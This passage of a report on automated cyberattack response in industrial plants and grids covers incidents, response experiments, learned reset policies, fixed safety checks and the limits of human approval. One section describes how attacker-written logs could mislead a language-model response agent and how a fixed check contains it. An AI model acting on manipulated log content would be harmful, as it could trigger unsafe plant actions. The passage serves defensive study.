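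In *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026) built many of these ideas into software for educational networks. A rule engine with fixed thresholds rates each alert's severity and selects the playbook. The software can act on a high-risk alert immediately if policy allows, but it needs an administrator's approval to act on a medium-risk alert. It puts low-risk sources on a watchlist, where repeated activity can raise their risk level.

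A small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, explains the alert and suggests what to investigate. It can't change the risk level or the playbook, or approve an action. Only a separate response engine can change the firewall. Just before acting, the engine checks the address against a list of protected addresses again, in case someone has added it since the alert arrived. Its firewall rules can expire automatically, and administrators can reverse them.

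If the software crashes partway through an action, the action may or may not have taken effect. After restarting, the software checks for the expected firewall rule. It marks the action as complete if it finds the rule and otherwise holds the incident for a person to review. It never simply repeats the playbook. This precaution matters even more in a plant, where repeating a command to start a pump or move a valve could have a physical effect.

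All 96 functional tests gave the expected result, including 30 with alerts at or near the rule engine's thresholds and ten of human approval. Two simulated crashes also ended as intended. These results show that the software follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good, because the researchers set the thresholds themselves and used simulated alerts.

The model contributed little. In 30 trials based on ten synthetic cases, the rules and a fixed set of reference notes always met every automatic quality criterion. With the model added, the output met them all in only 18 trials, even though a filter corrected it every time, and the analysis took about 38 seconds longer. When eight medium-risk alerts arrived together, the model handled them one at a time, and the longest wait was almost two minutes. Huynh and colleagues therefore recommend rules for familiar alerts and a model only where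 an alert needs more interpretation. Current frontier models are far more capable than this one, which ran on a single ordinary computer, and the cases favoured the rules because each had a prepared reference note. The experiment therefore supports keeping the model out of urgent steps more strongly than it supports leaving it out altogether.

For high-risk alerts, the model writes its analysis after containment, so it doesn't delay the response. For medium-risk alerts, it writes the analysis before the administrator decides, which adds about half a minute. A power grid or factory would have to change the rules more than the model. The design responds faster to more serious attacks, which reflects D, but it deals with C mainly through the list of protected addresses. A plant's rules would also need to account for whether the tank is nearly full or the turbine is starting up.

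### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The chief executive's account of its shutdown, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), shows how pre-authorisation can work without any automated response. Everyone in the company, from the chief executive to field operators, had authority to stop work if they believed the system's safety was at risk.

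Just before 5:00 on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the business network and told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped. The shutdown took 15 minutes but began almost an hour after the employee found the note. Blount doesn't say how much of that hour was spent checking, deciding or preparing.

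Colonial did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and it wanted to keep the malware out of the OT network. It began returning the pipelines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days later. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and one senator said nearly 16,000 petrol stations had none (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, hearing record, 2022). Colonial also paid a $4.4 million ransom, of which federal officials recovered $2.3 million, according to Utility Dive.

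At the time of the hearing, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the OT network. Blount defended the shutdown, telling senators that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised OT system justified it. Under the approval rule, a 1% chance justifies acting at once only if D is at least 99 times C, which is a demanding condition when C includes fuel shortages along the East Coast. But a conclusive check would have taken days, so D would have included days of possible access to the pipeline's controls.

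The five-day outage also overstates C. Blount said that Colonial needed to restore critical business systems before it could bring the whole pipeline back, so the attack might have interrupted deliveries even without the shutdown. In the meantime, the company ran small sections by hand, relying on the last of a generation of staff who knew how. Colonial's experience shows that a human decision can lead to a very costly precaution against a danger that may never have existed, though it doesn't show whether stopping was right.

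The US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, later proposed penalties of $986,400. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports the agency's allegation that poor planning for manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the national effects of the outage. The law firm Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* objects that such a penalty discourages companies from stopping as a precaution, and that PHMSA overlooked the safety benefit of not running a pipeline that an outsider might control. The first objection is fair if managers fear a fine whenever they stop, but the allegation concerned preparation. A company that can restart quickly has a lower C, which makes a precautionary shutdown easier to justify.

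### How far to extend automatic action

The main argument for wider automatic action is speed. Cazorla and colleagues argued in 2015 that the major weakness of systems that only send notifications is the delay before a person responds, and that immediate reactions can stop failures from spreading between connected infrastructures. Booz Allen's tests of AI agents have since strengthened this argument.

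The usual reply is that a mistaken response can spread too. Cazorla and colleagues accept this and conclude that automatic responses in critical systems need human supervision. Their conclusion is convincing for breakers and controllers but less so for an office account, where a mistake usually means someone loses an hour's work, while a delay may let the intruder into the plant.

Requiring approval also brings in knowledge the software lacks, such as that a colleague is testing a pump. Software can get some of this from work orders, but only if someone wrote it down. Another reason to keep a person involved is that someone should be accountable for a blackout. A signed playbook partly meets this concern because it records who accepted the risk, but it is less satisfactory when the software acts in circumstances its signers never imagined.

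More capable AI could make automatic action reasonable in more cases by raising p, the chance that an alert is true. It could also take over the check, with its own values of m and f. It would do much less to reduce C, because a hospital loses power whether a person or a program opens the breaker. Actions that do little harm when they are mistaken are therefore likely to become automatic first.

A plant can test whether an action is ready to run without approval by leaving it in approval mode and recording how often the software's proposals turn out to be right. This works well for a vendor's session, where the threshold is a few per cent, but it can take decades when the threshold is high. To be 95% confident that more than 95% of a detector's alerts are true, a plant would need 59 true alerts in a row, which would take 59 years at one real attack a year. Staged attacks can show whether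 the detector notices an intruder, but they can't show what share of its alerts are true in normal operation, because they make attacks more common and so raise that share.

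## What automated responses do and what they can break

The harm from acting on a false alert (C in the previous section's rule) depends on what the response interrupts and how long staff take to undo it. Responses that act closer to the physical process tend to interrupt more and take longer to undo.

### Blocking and rerouting traffic

A firewall rule that drops traffic from one address stops an intruder from sending more commands from there. It doesn't reverse commands that have already arrived, so an operator still has to check the set points. The rule also blocks everything else that uses the address, including readings from several devices if the address belongs to a gateway that passes them on. Staff can undo the block by deleting the rule, but some older control programs don't reconnect by themselves and need a restart.

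*Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems* (Elicha and Lopez, 2025) tests this kind of response on a laboratory model of a power generation site with real PLCs. The software, EAIRS, can take five actions of increasing severity: do nothing, limit a device's outgoing traffic to known destinations, limit traffic in both directions, disable password logins and freeze open sessions, or kill every process that isn't on an approved list. After a waiting period, it can automatically restore the device's earlier settings.

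When an attacker began downloading malicious software, EAIRS blocked the connection after about 0.8 minutes on average. It took about 4 minutes to stop password guessing. It didn't respond to the network scans that came first, or to an attacker browsing a device's files after logging in, because the IDS that feeds it detected neither.

Blocking was not enough when the attacker was sending stolen data out, because the attacker saw the firewall settings change and changed them back. EAIRS then disabled password logins and killed all unapproved processes, and the device recovered after about 7 minutes. The attacker could probably undo the block because the firewall was on the compromised device, so a rule on a separate firewall would have been harder to reverse. Elicha and Lopez report when the device's processor load and traffic returned to normal, but not whether the simulated power station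 lost any readings or output in the meantime.

Software-defined networking (SDN) lets a defender reroute traffic instead of dropping it. A central program controls where every switch sends each kind of message. It could divert an unfamiliar computer's commands to a decoy, or send the operator's requests to a standby PLC. This cuts an intruder off from the real equipment and may keep the operator's screen working. The defender can restore the old routes quickly because the program sets them all, but an intruder who takes over the program can redirect all the network's traffic.

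Le and Stadler (2026) report in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* that earlier SDN responses for control systems followed rules that experts wrote and maintained. Such rules must account for timing, since rerouting a substation's GOOSE message through an inspection device could make it miss its 4-millisecond limit. They must also avoid overloading old equipment. In 2006, a reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had to shut down after heavy data traffic locked up the controllers of two water pumps, as Krebs (2008) recounts in *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*.

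### Quarantining a file

Quarantine moves a suspicious file to a place where it can't run. This can stop malware before it starts, as EDR did at a Polish heat and power plant in December 2025. However, a copy already running in memory may continue until it is stopped. If the file belongs to the control software, staff have to restore it, add an exception so the security software doesn't remove it again, and restart the program before the operator's screen works properly.

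Killing processes carries a similar risk. EAIRS updates its list of approved processes while a device is in a normal, safe state. A tool that engineers use only once a year, for example to load new firmware, might not be on the list when they need it.

Response software can also do damage even when it is not responding to a threat. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR software for Windows, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike's analysis found that the update made the software try to read a 21st input value when it had only 20. Because the software runs deep inside the operating system, where it can stop malware early, its failure crashed the whole computer.

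CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the faulty file on each one by hand. If that takes 20 minutes per computer, one technician needs ten hours for a plant with 30 operator screens and servers. PLCs don't run this kind of software, so they would normally keep working, but the operator would lose view of them. A plant can reduce this danger by trying each update on a spare HMI first and never updating both screens for the same process on the same day. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases. Waiting for a staged release delays protection against new malware, but for an operator's only screen this is probably the smaller risk.

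### Resetting a host

Restarting a computer ends the intruder's session and clears malware that exists only in memory. It also erases evidence in memory, and malware that has altered the disk may return. A defender can't undo a restart and can only wait for the machine to come back, then check its programs, clock and set points.

The wait is dangerous if operators need to intervene in the process in the meantime. Krebs describes a pipeline rupture near Bellingham, Washington, in June 1999 that killed two children and an 18-year-old. Investigators found that a computer failure just before the accident had locked out the control room, so technicians couldn't relieve the pressure. An automatic restart at the wrong moment could have a similar effect.

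A restart can also unintentionally affect another machine. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed an update on a computer in the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer monitored data from a control system, and the update synchronised the two. Rebooting the computer also reset the control system's data, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours. Technicians at the company knew that some office and control computers exchanged data in both directions, but the engineer didn't know that this reboot would force a reset in the control system.

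The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) records a real drop in cooling water after the plant lost the flow of feedwater, which supplies the reactor. Krebs writes instead that safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a drop. The reactor shut down automatically, and the water level kept falling to about 60 inches below the instrument's zero mark, still about 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Emergency cooling restored the level, although operators had to control one system by hand because its flow was oscillating. The two accounts are compatible if the reset disturbed the feedwater controls, in which case the safety systems responded correctly. The notice dates from the same day and gives no cause.

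Rebooting an office computer looks harmless, and security software can do it automatically, although nobody at Hatch was responding to an attack. A consultant whom Krebs interviewed estimated that replacement power after such a shutdown costs about $1 million a day. C would then be about $2 million for a machine that an analyst would probably have classed as office equipment.

### Replacing a suspect sensor reading

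If an attacker falsifies a sensor, blocking a connection may come too late, because the controller is already acting on a false value. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues proposed replacing the suspect reading with an estimate. Their software predicts each reading from a simple linear model of the plant and compares the prediction with the reported value, using the cumulative-sum test described earlier. When the sum passes its threshold, the software sends the controller the prediction.

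In one experiment, researchers tested an automated response on a simulated chemical reactor whose pressure was meant to stay below 3,000 kilopascals. In one attack, the sensor reported half the real pressure, so the controller let the pressure rise. Without the response, the pressure reached that limit after 23.2 hours of simulated time. With it, the software switched from the sensor reading to its own estimate of the pressure at 10.7 hours, and the pressure stayed at a safe level.

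Cárdenas and colleagues then tested what the same response would do after a false alarm. The detector raised no alarms in 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each, so they cut its thresholds to a tenth and repeated the runs. This produced 220 false alarms, or about one for every 180 hours of operation. The highest pressure after a false alarm was 2,794 kPa in their results table (2,779 in their text), compared with 2,757 kPa in the runs without alarms. The mistaken responses therefore reduced the reactor's pressure margin only slightly.

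This is one of the few experiments to measure what a response does when the alert is wrong, and the result is encouraging. But the reactor was an easy case because it followed the linear model closely and took at least ten hours to reach an unsafe state. Cárdenas and colleagues warn that many large control systems are less resilient. The false alarms also occurred while nothing was wrong with the plant. If a valve stuck and the pressure really rose, the sensor would report this correctly, but the reading would disagree with the model, so the software would replace it with a normal-looking estimate. The controller would then fail to respond to a real emergency. A safety instrumented system with its own pressure sensor would still protect the reactor, provided that the software couldn't replace that reading too.

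Staff undo the substitution by reconnecting the controller to the sensor once they trust the sensor. If the estimate has drifted from the true pressure, a sudden switch can make the controller overreact, so it is better to move gradually from the estimate to the sensor reading. Cárdenas and colleagues intended the estimate only as a stopgap until a person could investigate, and thought the person could take a couple of hours on this reactor.

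### Separating the plant from the office network

Cutting the link between the office and plant networks stops an intruder who is working through it, but not malware that is already inside the plant and needs no further instructions. It also interrupts production orders, suppliers' remote support and the copying of plant data to the office. If a server in the office network checks the plant's passwords, operators may be unable to log in to their own screens.

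Reconnecting takes seconds, but deciding that it is safe can take days. Staff usually need to check both sides first, then restore one service at a time. A plant may also discover during an attack that something essential depended on the link, as Hatch's systems depended on synchronised data. A planned disconnection on a quiet day is an easy way to find such dependencies. After the shutdown, Hatch's engineers physically removed the network connections between the affected servers so no one would have to cut them in an emergency.

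### Disconnecting part of a grid

A grid operator can also isolate compromised equipment electrically. *Distributed Energy Resources Cybersecurity Outlook* (2022) reviews defences for distributed energy resources, small grid-connected equipment such as solar panels and batteries. It describes isolating compromised devices and using the rest to balance supply and demand.

Generation has to match demand at every moment. Suppose an operator separates a district from the main grid, and the district uses 10 megawatts (MW) but has only 8 MW of trusted generation. Unless software disconnects 2 MW of customer demand within seconds, the frequency falls, protective equipment disconnects more generators, and the whole district may lose power. To reconnect the district, staff must match its voltage, frequency and phase to the main grid before they close the breaker. This takes much longer than deleting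 a firewall rule, and customers are without power in the meantime.

In *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) found 571 exposed and vulnerable solar devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, with a combined capacity of 41.1 MW. They simulated an attack using these devices on a realistic model of the island's grid. Voltage fell more than 10% below normal at 18 of the 37 connection points, and 6 of the 89 lines became overloaded. These conditions can damage equipment and force protective disconnections. The results are an upper limit because the simulation assumed that the attacker chose the most harmful settings for every device.

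Disconnecting all 571 inverters (the electronics that convert a solar panel's output for the grid) would remove at most 41.1 MW, which other power stations might replace. It would also stop the attacker from controlling voltage through them. Disconnection is therefore the lesser harm in such a case, but it may be difficult. The inverters belong to many owners, and the utility may not have a separate switch for each. Opening the breaker for a whole street would disconnect the inverters but also black out the houses.

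### Responses that an attacker provokes

An attacker who knows how the software responds may be able to disrupt a plant without controlling it, by making a vital server look hostile so that the software cuts it off. Suppose a rule blocks an address for 30 minutes after a forbidden command. An attacker who can make such commands appear to come from the SCADA server could keep it blocked all day with 48 forgeries. A cap of two blocks a day, similar to the one suggested earlier for vendor sessions, would limit the blocking to one hour a day.

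Requiring approval before blocking an essential machine, such as the SCADA server, is better than exempting it from blocking altogether, because an exemption would also protect an intruder who had taken it over. It is also useful to require evidence that is hard to fake with the same access to the network. For example, an attacker who can forge network messages may be unable to change the reading of a level sensor with its own cable.

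Software that takes harsher action when an alert persists is particularly easy to manipulate, since a steady supply of false alerts might move it from blocking traffic to killing processes. EAIRS partly guards against this by giving each action a reputation score, which starts at 100 and falls if the same device raises another alert soon after the action. When the score is too low, the software's rules stop using that action and pass the alert to a learned agent. This avoids repeating an action that isn't working, but the agent may choose a harsher one. For any device that controls the physical process, passing the alert to a person would be safer.

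Substituting sensor readings also needs a limit, because an attacker might trigger the substitution so that the controller no longer receives accurate data on the plant's state. Limiting how long the substitution lasts, and alerting the operator when it starts, would reduce this danger. All these limits also slow the response to a genuine attack, so each one has to be based on how much harm the action can do if someone triggers it deliberately.

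### Learning when to reset

The responses described so far follow hand-written rules. Le and Stadler instead trained software to choose when to act. They built a test plant from software containers that imitate the real machines and exchange real network traffic. The plant had three supervisory computers (two HMIs and an engineering workstation), two PLCs and two water tanks. An attacker started in the office network and tried to reach the tanks.

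They modeled the defender's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to represent a series of decisions made without seeing the true state of the world. Each supervisory computer is in one of five states: the attacker has not discovered it, has discovered it, has scanned it, has broken into it, or has learned from it how to control the PLCs. Each tank is either normal or corrupted. Including the attacker's last action, the model has 7,500 possible states.

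The defender sees none of this directly. Every 30 seconds it receives six packet counts, one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for each supervisory computer and one for each PLC. Ordinary work also produces packets, so a high count may suggest an attack but doesn't prove one. The software keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every observation. If it assigns a 10% probability to a break-in at the workstation, and the new count is nine times as likely during a break-in as during normal work, the probability rises to 50%.

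At each step, the defender can do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything at once. A reset reboots the machine and gives it new passwords and a new network address. The software tries to minimize the total of the following costs.

| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computer scanned | 0.2 per step |
| Computer broken into | 1.5 per step |
| Computer ready for use against the PLCs | 3.5 per step |
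| Tank corrupted | 10 per step |
| Reset one computer | 2 |
| Reset one tank process | 3 |
| Reset everything | 12 |

These numbers largely determine what the software learns. Suppose one computer is ready for use against the PLCs and one tank is corrupted, which carries a penalty of 13.5 per step. Resetting the computer now and the tank in the next step brings a total penalty of 28.5, including the harm in the meantime, even if the attacker does nothing more. Resetting everything at once brings 25.5. The full reset therefore scores better, although in a real plant it would leave the operator without a screen while both controllers restarted. The penalty for resetting a tank process is also fixed at 3, whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow.

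EAIRS has a similar problem with its learned agent. The software calculates the agent's reward by subtracting a penalty for the action from the improvement in the device's condition, then multiplying the result by how critical the device is. Because the multiplication scales the benefit and the penalty equally, it doesn't by itself make the agent choose less disruptive actions for an important controller.

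### Two ways to learn, and the results

Working out the best action for every possible belief would take too much computing, so Le and Stadler used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that improves a policy by trial and error and limits how far it changes at each update. They used two versions with different inputs. k-Obs-PPO receives only the latest one or four sets of packet counts. BF-PPO keeps 500 guesses about the true state, discards those that fit the new counts badly, and gives the policy the share of remaining guesses in which each computer or tank is in each state.

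The researchers recorded packet counts over 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, about 14 days, to learn how the counts relate to an attack. They estimated that a full model, covering every state and every defensive action, would need about 100 million periods, or nearly a century of recording. They simplified the model by assuming that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing. It therefore ignores the effect of the defender's actions, such as rebooting a computer, which reduces the number of packets it sends.

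Le and Stadler trained the policies in a fast simulator, then tested them against three attackers on the emulated plant. One attacked the tanks as quickly as possible, another explored the network first, and a third avoided machines that the defender had just reset. BF-PPO had the lowest costs of the learned policies against all three, and came close to an idealised defender with access to the true state of every machine. It did somewhat worse on the emulated plant than in the simulator, as they had expected. Giving the simpler policy four sets of counts instead of one generally worsened its results.

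In the simulator, BF-PPO also beat a simple rule that resets a machine when its expected cost, given the probability of each state, passes a threshold based on the cost of a reset. If the threshold equals that cost, the rule resets a tank process once it is more than 30% likely to be corrupted. Le and Stadler don't report how the rule did on the emulated plant, so it is less certain that BF-PPO would beat it there.

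The comparison with the all-seeing defender is impressive, but it depends on knowledge that a plant wouldn't have. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that BF-PPO uses a model of the attacker's behavior to update the probability that each computer is compromised. A real intruder may behave differently. Pogorelec suggests that these probabilities may be the most useful part, because a console could show them to an analyst without resetting anything.

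Le and Stadler state other limits. They studied one small system and didn't test whether the policy works on another. In their model, both sides act simultaneously, once per step, and every action takes effect immediately. In a real plant, a PLC needs time to restart, and the other machines need its new address before they can communicate with it. Resetting the controller also doesn't return the water in a tank to its old level. A step of 30 seconds is far too long for the fast-filling tank described earlier.

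The model's most serious omission for a power grid or factory is operational safety. It has no constraint that prevents the software from resetting a controller at a dangerous moment, and Le and Stadler leave such constraints to future work.

### A fixed check between the software and the plant

One way to add a constraint is to put a separate program between the learned policy and the equipment. The policy proposes an action, and the program compares it with fixed rules and current readings before passing it on. For a tank whose pump stops while its PLC restarts, the rule might be

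*current level − rate of fall × restart time > lowest safe level*

If the level falls by 10 centimetres a minute, it drops 20 centimetres during a two-minute restart. With a lowest safe level of 2 metres, the check permits a restart at 3 metres but not at 2.1 metres. When the check does not permit a restart, it can substitute a milder action, such as blocking the PLC's outside connections, and call the operator.

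The check doesn't depend on the policy's reason for requesting a PLC restart, so it also suits an agent built on a language model. Such an agent reads logs that an attacker may have partly written. Researchers at Georgia Tech have shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). If the agent can only request actions from a short list, and the check uses only the request and the state of the plant, a misleading log entry can't cause the check to allow a forbidden restart.

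A misleading sensor can still cause the safety check to allow a harmful action, so the level reading has to come from a source that the attacker is unlikely to control. The rules also have to cover combinations of actions, since restarting either of two pumps' controllers may be safe while restarting both is not. The check can block a harmful action, but it can't make the response policy act when inaction is harmful. A policy trained without the check may keep proposing restarts that the check blocks while the attack continues. Training the policy with the check in place should help, because the policy then learns which alternatives it can use.

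Some proposed safeguards depend only on how likely the alert is to be true. *From Detection to Response* (Islam and Saha, 2026) describes a system for ordinary networks in which a language model writes advice for analysts and a separate classifier gives each alert a confidence score. The plan calls for a fully automated response at 0.95 or above, and for an analyst to review the alert within 15 minutes if the score is between 0.70 and 0.95. Fixed thresholds are easy to understand, but they don't account for what the response would interrupt. In the earlier hospital example, acting at once required 99.95% certainty. Because of the base-rate problem, the classifier's confidence scores may also be far too high in a real plant.

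### Tests and projects in 2025 and 2026

Most of this work is still in laboratories. EAIRS ran on physical equipment, but in a testbed. Le and Stadler plan to move to an industrial testbed with a partner and include safety constraints. Commercial products for plants, such as Nozomi Arc, block files but don't automate the decision to restart a controller.

The most ambitious project for the power grid is DerGuard, which Georgia Tech leads with $4.2 million from the US Department of Energy. The university's March 2024 announcement, *Department of Energy Awards $4.2 Million to Guard Power Grid*, describes AI that would automatically find and stop threats to solar panels, batteries and vehicle chargers. The team planned to start by identifying the devices that would let an attacker do the most damage, so that a utility could examine and repair those first. This work can be done weeks before an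 attack, which leaves plenty of time for a person to approve it.

Smith (2026) reports in *Securing the Grid's Edge* that by July 2026 the project was testing weaknesses on real control equipment. Partners at the University of Illinois had built a generic model of a solar site after months of talks with the industry. Their tests use only the data side of the equipment, with no live power, so they can show how far an intruder might get but not how an automated disconnection would affect the voltage. The first phase was due to end in September 2026, and the Department of Energy had not yet decided whether to extend the project by a year. Neither the announcement nor Smith gives results for an automated response.

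Saman Zonouz, who leads DerGuard, argued in September 2026 that the grid should be able to keep operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker takes control of it. For response software, this means relays, local controllers and the operator's manual controls have to work without it, and staff need to be able to switch it off without going through the software itself.

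## How human checking goes wrong

Human approval protects a plant only if the person approving can catch the software's mistakes. Many security professionals trust people to do this. In the second survey by Asiri and colleagues, 19 of the 20 participants favoured keeping a human in the loop, and 12 thought analysts were better than automated systems at detecting anomalies.

Designers often automate a decision because a computer can make it faster and take more into account than a person can, then ask a person to check the computer's decisions as it makes them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) calls this an "impossible task", because the person can't redo the work in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. That is a little too pessimistic for security responses, since an operator may know something the software doesn't. But experiments have since shown that people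 also miss errors that they have the time and information to catch.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without properly weighing other evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested it with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

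One group worked without help. The other three had software that diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told these students that the software was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The students could open each reading they needed with a mouse click.

| What the software did | Average time to correct repair order | Students who got the misdiagnosed fault wrong |
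|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Longest | 1 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the steps to take | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the steps once the student approved | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 |

Altogether, 18 of the 42 students with software followed the wrong diagnosis. The differences between their three groups are small enough to be chance.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the software was wrong, but they spent no longer on each reading than usual. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the software. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some of the others had looked without taking anything in. They ran a second experiment with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation just after each student's decision and asked what the student had seen. The results suggested that people can accept a wrong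 answer from the software because they check too little, notice the contradiction but discount it, or look at the reading without registering it. A log showing that an analyst opened all the right records before approving a response is therefore weak evidence that the analyst checked it.

The software was still useful overall. Students using it diagnosed ordinary faults correctly almost 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without it. When the software was wrong, 57% of the students using it were right. On these figures, the software improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 21% of its diagnoses are wrong. But this calculation treats the errors as random, and an attacker who can influence the advice, for example by planting misleading log entries, could make it wrong when a mistake would do the most harm.

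The students also checked less when checking took more effort. They completed 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it reacted. The group whose software carried out the repair was the most likely to skip those adjustments. In a plant, the equivalent steps would be phoning the control room or sending someone to read a gauge, and a busy analyst would probably drop these checks first.

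That group was also the fastest to approve, although its software gave the same diagnoses as everyone else's. This is a drawback of approval mode, where people can finish sooner by clicking sooner. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a similar task in which the software acted unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time. People using that version spent longer cross-checking the diagnosis and coped better when the software later failed completely. The fixed wait may explain the extra checking, since clicking sooner gained them nothing. Practice effects also make the result hard to interpret, but a short delay before the approve button becomes active would be easy to try.

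Professionals make this mistake too. In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues summarise, pilots used software that identified which part of the aircraft was icing up. They made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the software was right, and fewer when it was wrong. Wrong information had a stronger effect when the software also recommended what to do.

### Missing what the software missed

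If the software raises no alert during an attack, someone has to notice the problem on their own, usually while watching screens on which nothing seems to be happening. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments going back to 1950 and reports that even highly motivated people can't watch such a display effectively for more than about half an hour. Asking operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

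Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If a tank has a leak, the PLC runs the pump longer to keep the level normal. The operator may see nothing odd until the pump is running all the time and the level starts to fall.

Software can also narrow what people look at. As the first life-support experiment went on, the students opened fewer of the readings that were helpful but not essential for checking the diagnosis, while still opening about 94% of the essential ones. This was efficient, but someone who looks only at the evidence for and against a diagnosis is unlikely to spot a second problem the software hasn't mentioned. The experiment included no such problem, so it can't show how many students would have missed one.

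An analyst who reviews only a detector's alerts can lower the share of attacks that a plant responds to, because the analyst may dismiss real attacks but can't find the ones the detector missed. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and the analyst wrongly dismisses 10% of the true alerts. The plant then responds to 81% of attacks, though the analyst also filters out false alerts, which may well be worth the loss. If the process operator independently notices half of the attacks that the detector misses, the share rises to 86%. Operators noticed 20% of the incidents in the latest SANS survey.

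### Ignoring alerts after many false ones

People who receive many false alerts can start to dismiss alerts without checking them properly, which security staff call alert fatigue. Asiri and colleagues list it among the problems that can make staff overlook signs of an attack. Their evidence comes from a survey of professionals, so it shows that people in the field recognise the problem but doesn't measure how many real alerts they miss.

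The habit forms easily when most alerts are false. The example detector described earlier raises about 1,000 false alerts and ten true ones a day, so an analyst who dismissed them all would be right 99% of the time. A manager who measured accuracy or speed would rate this analyst as excellent. The share of real or staged attacks that the analyst catches is a much better measure.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues compared students who had seen the software fail with students who had not. Failures lowered trust more than a run of correct diagnoses raised it. Losing trust in a diagnosis can be useful because it makes people check the readings themselves, whereas people who lose trust in an alert stop looking at all.

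Alert fatigue also affects which actions should wait for approval. In the earlier example of a vendor's remote session, the checker dismissed 10% of true alerts, and cutting the session at once was worthwhile if the chance of an intruder was above 0.7%. If fatigue raises the share dismissed to 50%, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. Fatigue therefore strengthens the case for letting software take easily reversed actions by itself, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a false alert that opens a hospital's breaker.

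### Losing track of the process

Someone who controls a process by hand knows what it has been doing, what they have just changed and what they expect to happen next. This knowledge takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions that operators who control a plant manually may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for how it is behaving. When software suddenly prompts someone for a decision, they have had no such preparation. If the recovery margin is five minutes, they have to decide from what they can learn from a few screens.

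Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which participants used an expert system for a planning task and then had to continue without it. They took longer to decide than before, and the group whose system had proposed a decision and carried it out with their consent slowed down the most.

Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51), but worse performance when people had to take over (−0.34) and poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). The results were worst where software chose the action as well as analysing the situation, as it does in all three response modes.

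Results varied considerably between the individual experiments, and some found no loss of awareness. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with a complex real system, and would rather build knowledge by studying work in those settings. That is a fair reason not to apply the correlations to a particular control room. But people still need time to catch up with a process they haven't been following, whatever the exact correlations are.

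### Losing manual skill

Taking over also requires the skill to control the process. According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Without practice, an experienced operator gradually loses this skill. The loss matters most in an emergency, when the process is already behaving strangely and the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last adjustment.

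At the end of the first life-support experiment, the students, who had used the software for two hours, went back to working by hand. Those who had carried out the repair steps themselves kept the oxygen level within limits better than at the start, while those whose software had carried out the steps did slightly worse than at the start. All three groups had become faster at diagnosing faults. Two hours is too short to forget much, so the result mainly shows that people miss out on practice when software does a task for them. According to Manzey and colleagues, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also found that people had the most trouble returning to manual control after using software that carried out the actions.

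Over a career, the loss of skill could be much larger. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. Colonial Pipeline was in roughly this position during its 2021 shutdown.

### The Ukrainian grid attack of December 2015

None of these experiments involved an attack, which can falsify readings or prevent the operator from using the controls. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine. These were the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power cuts.

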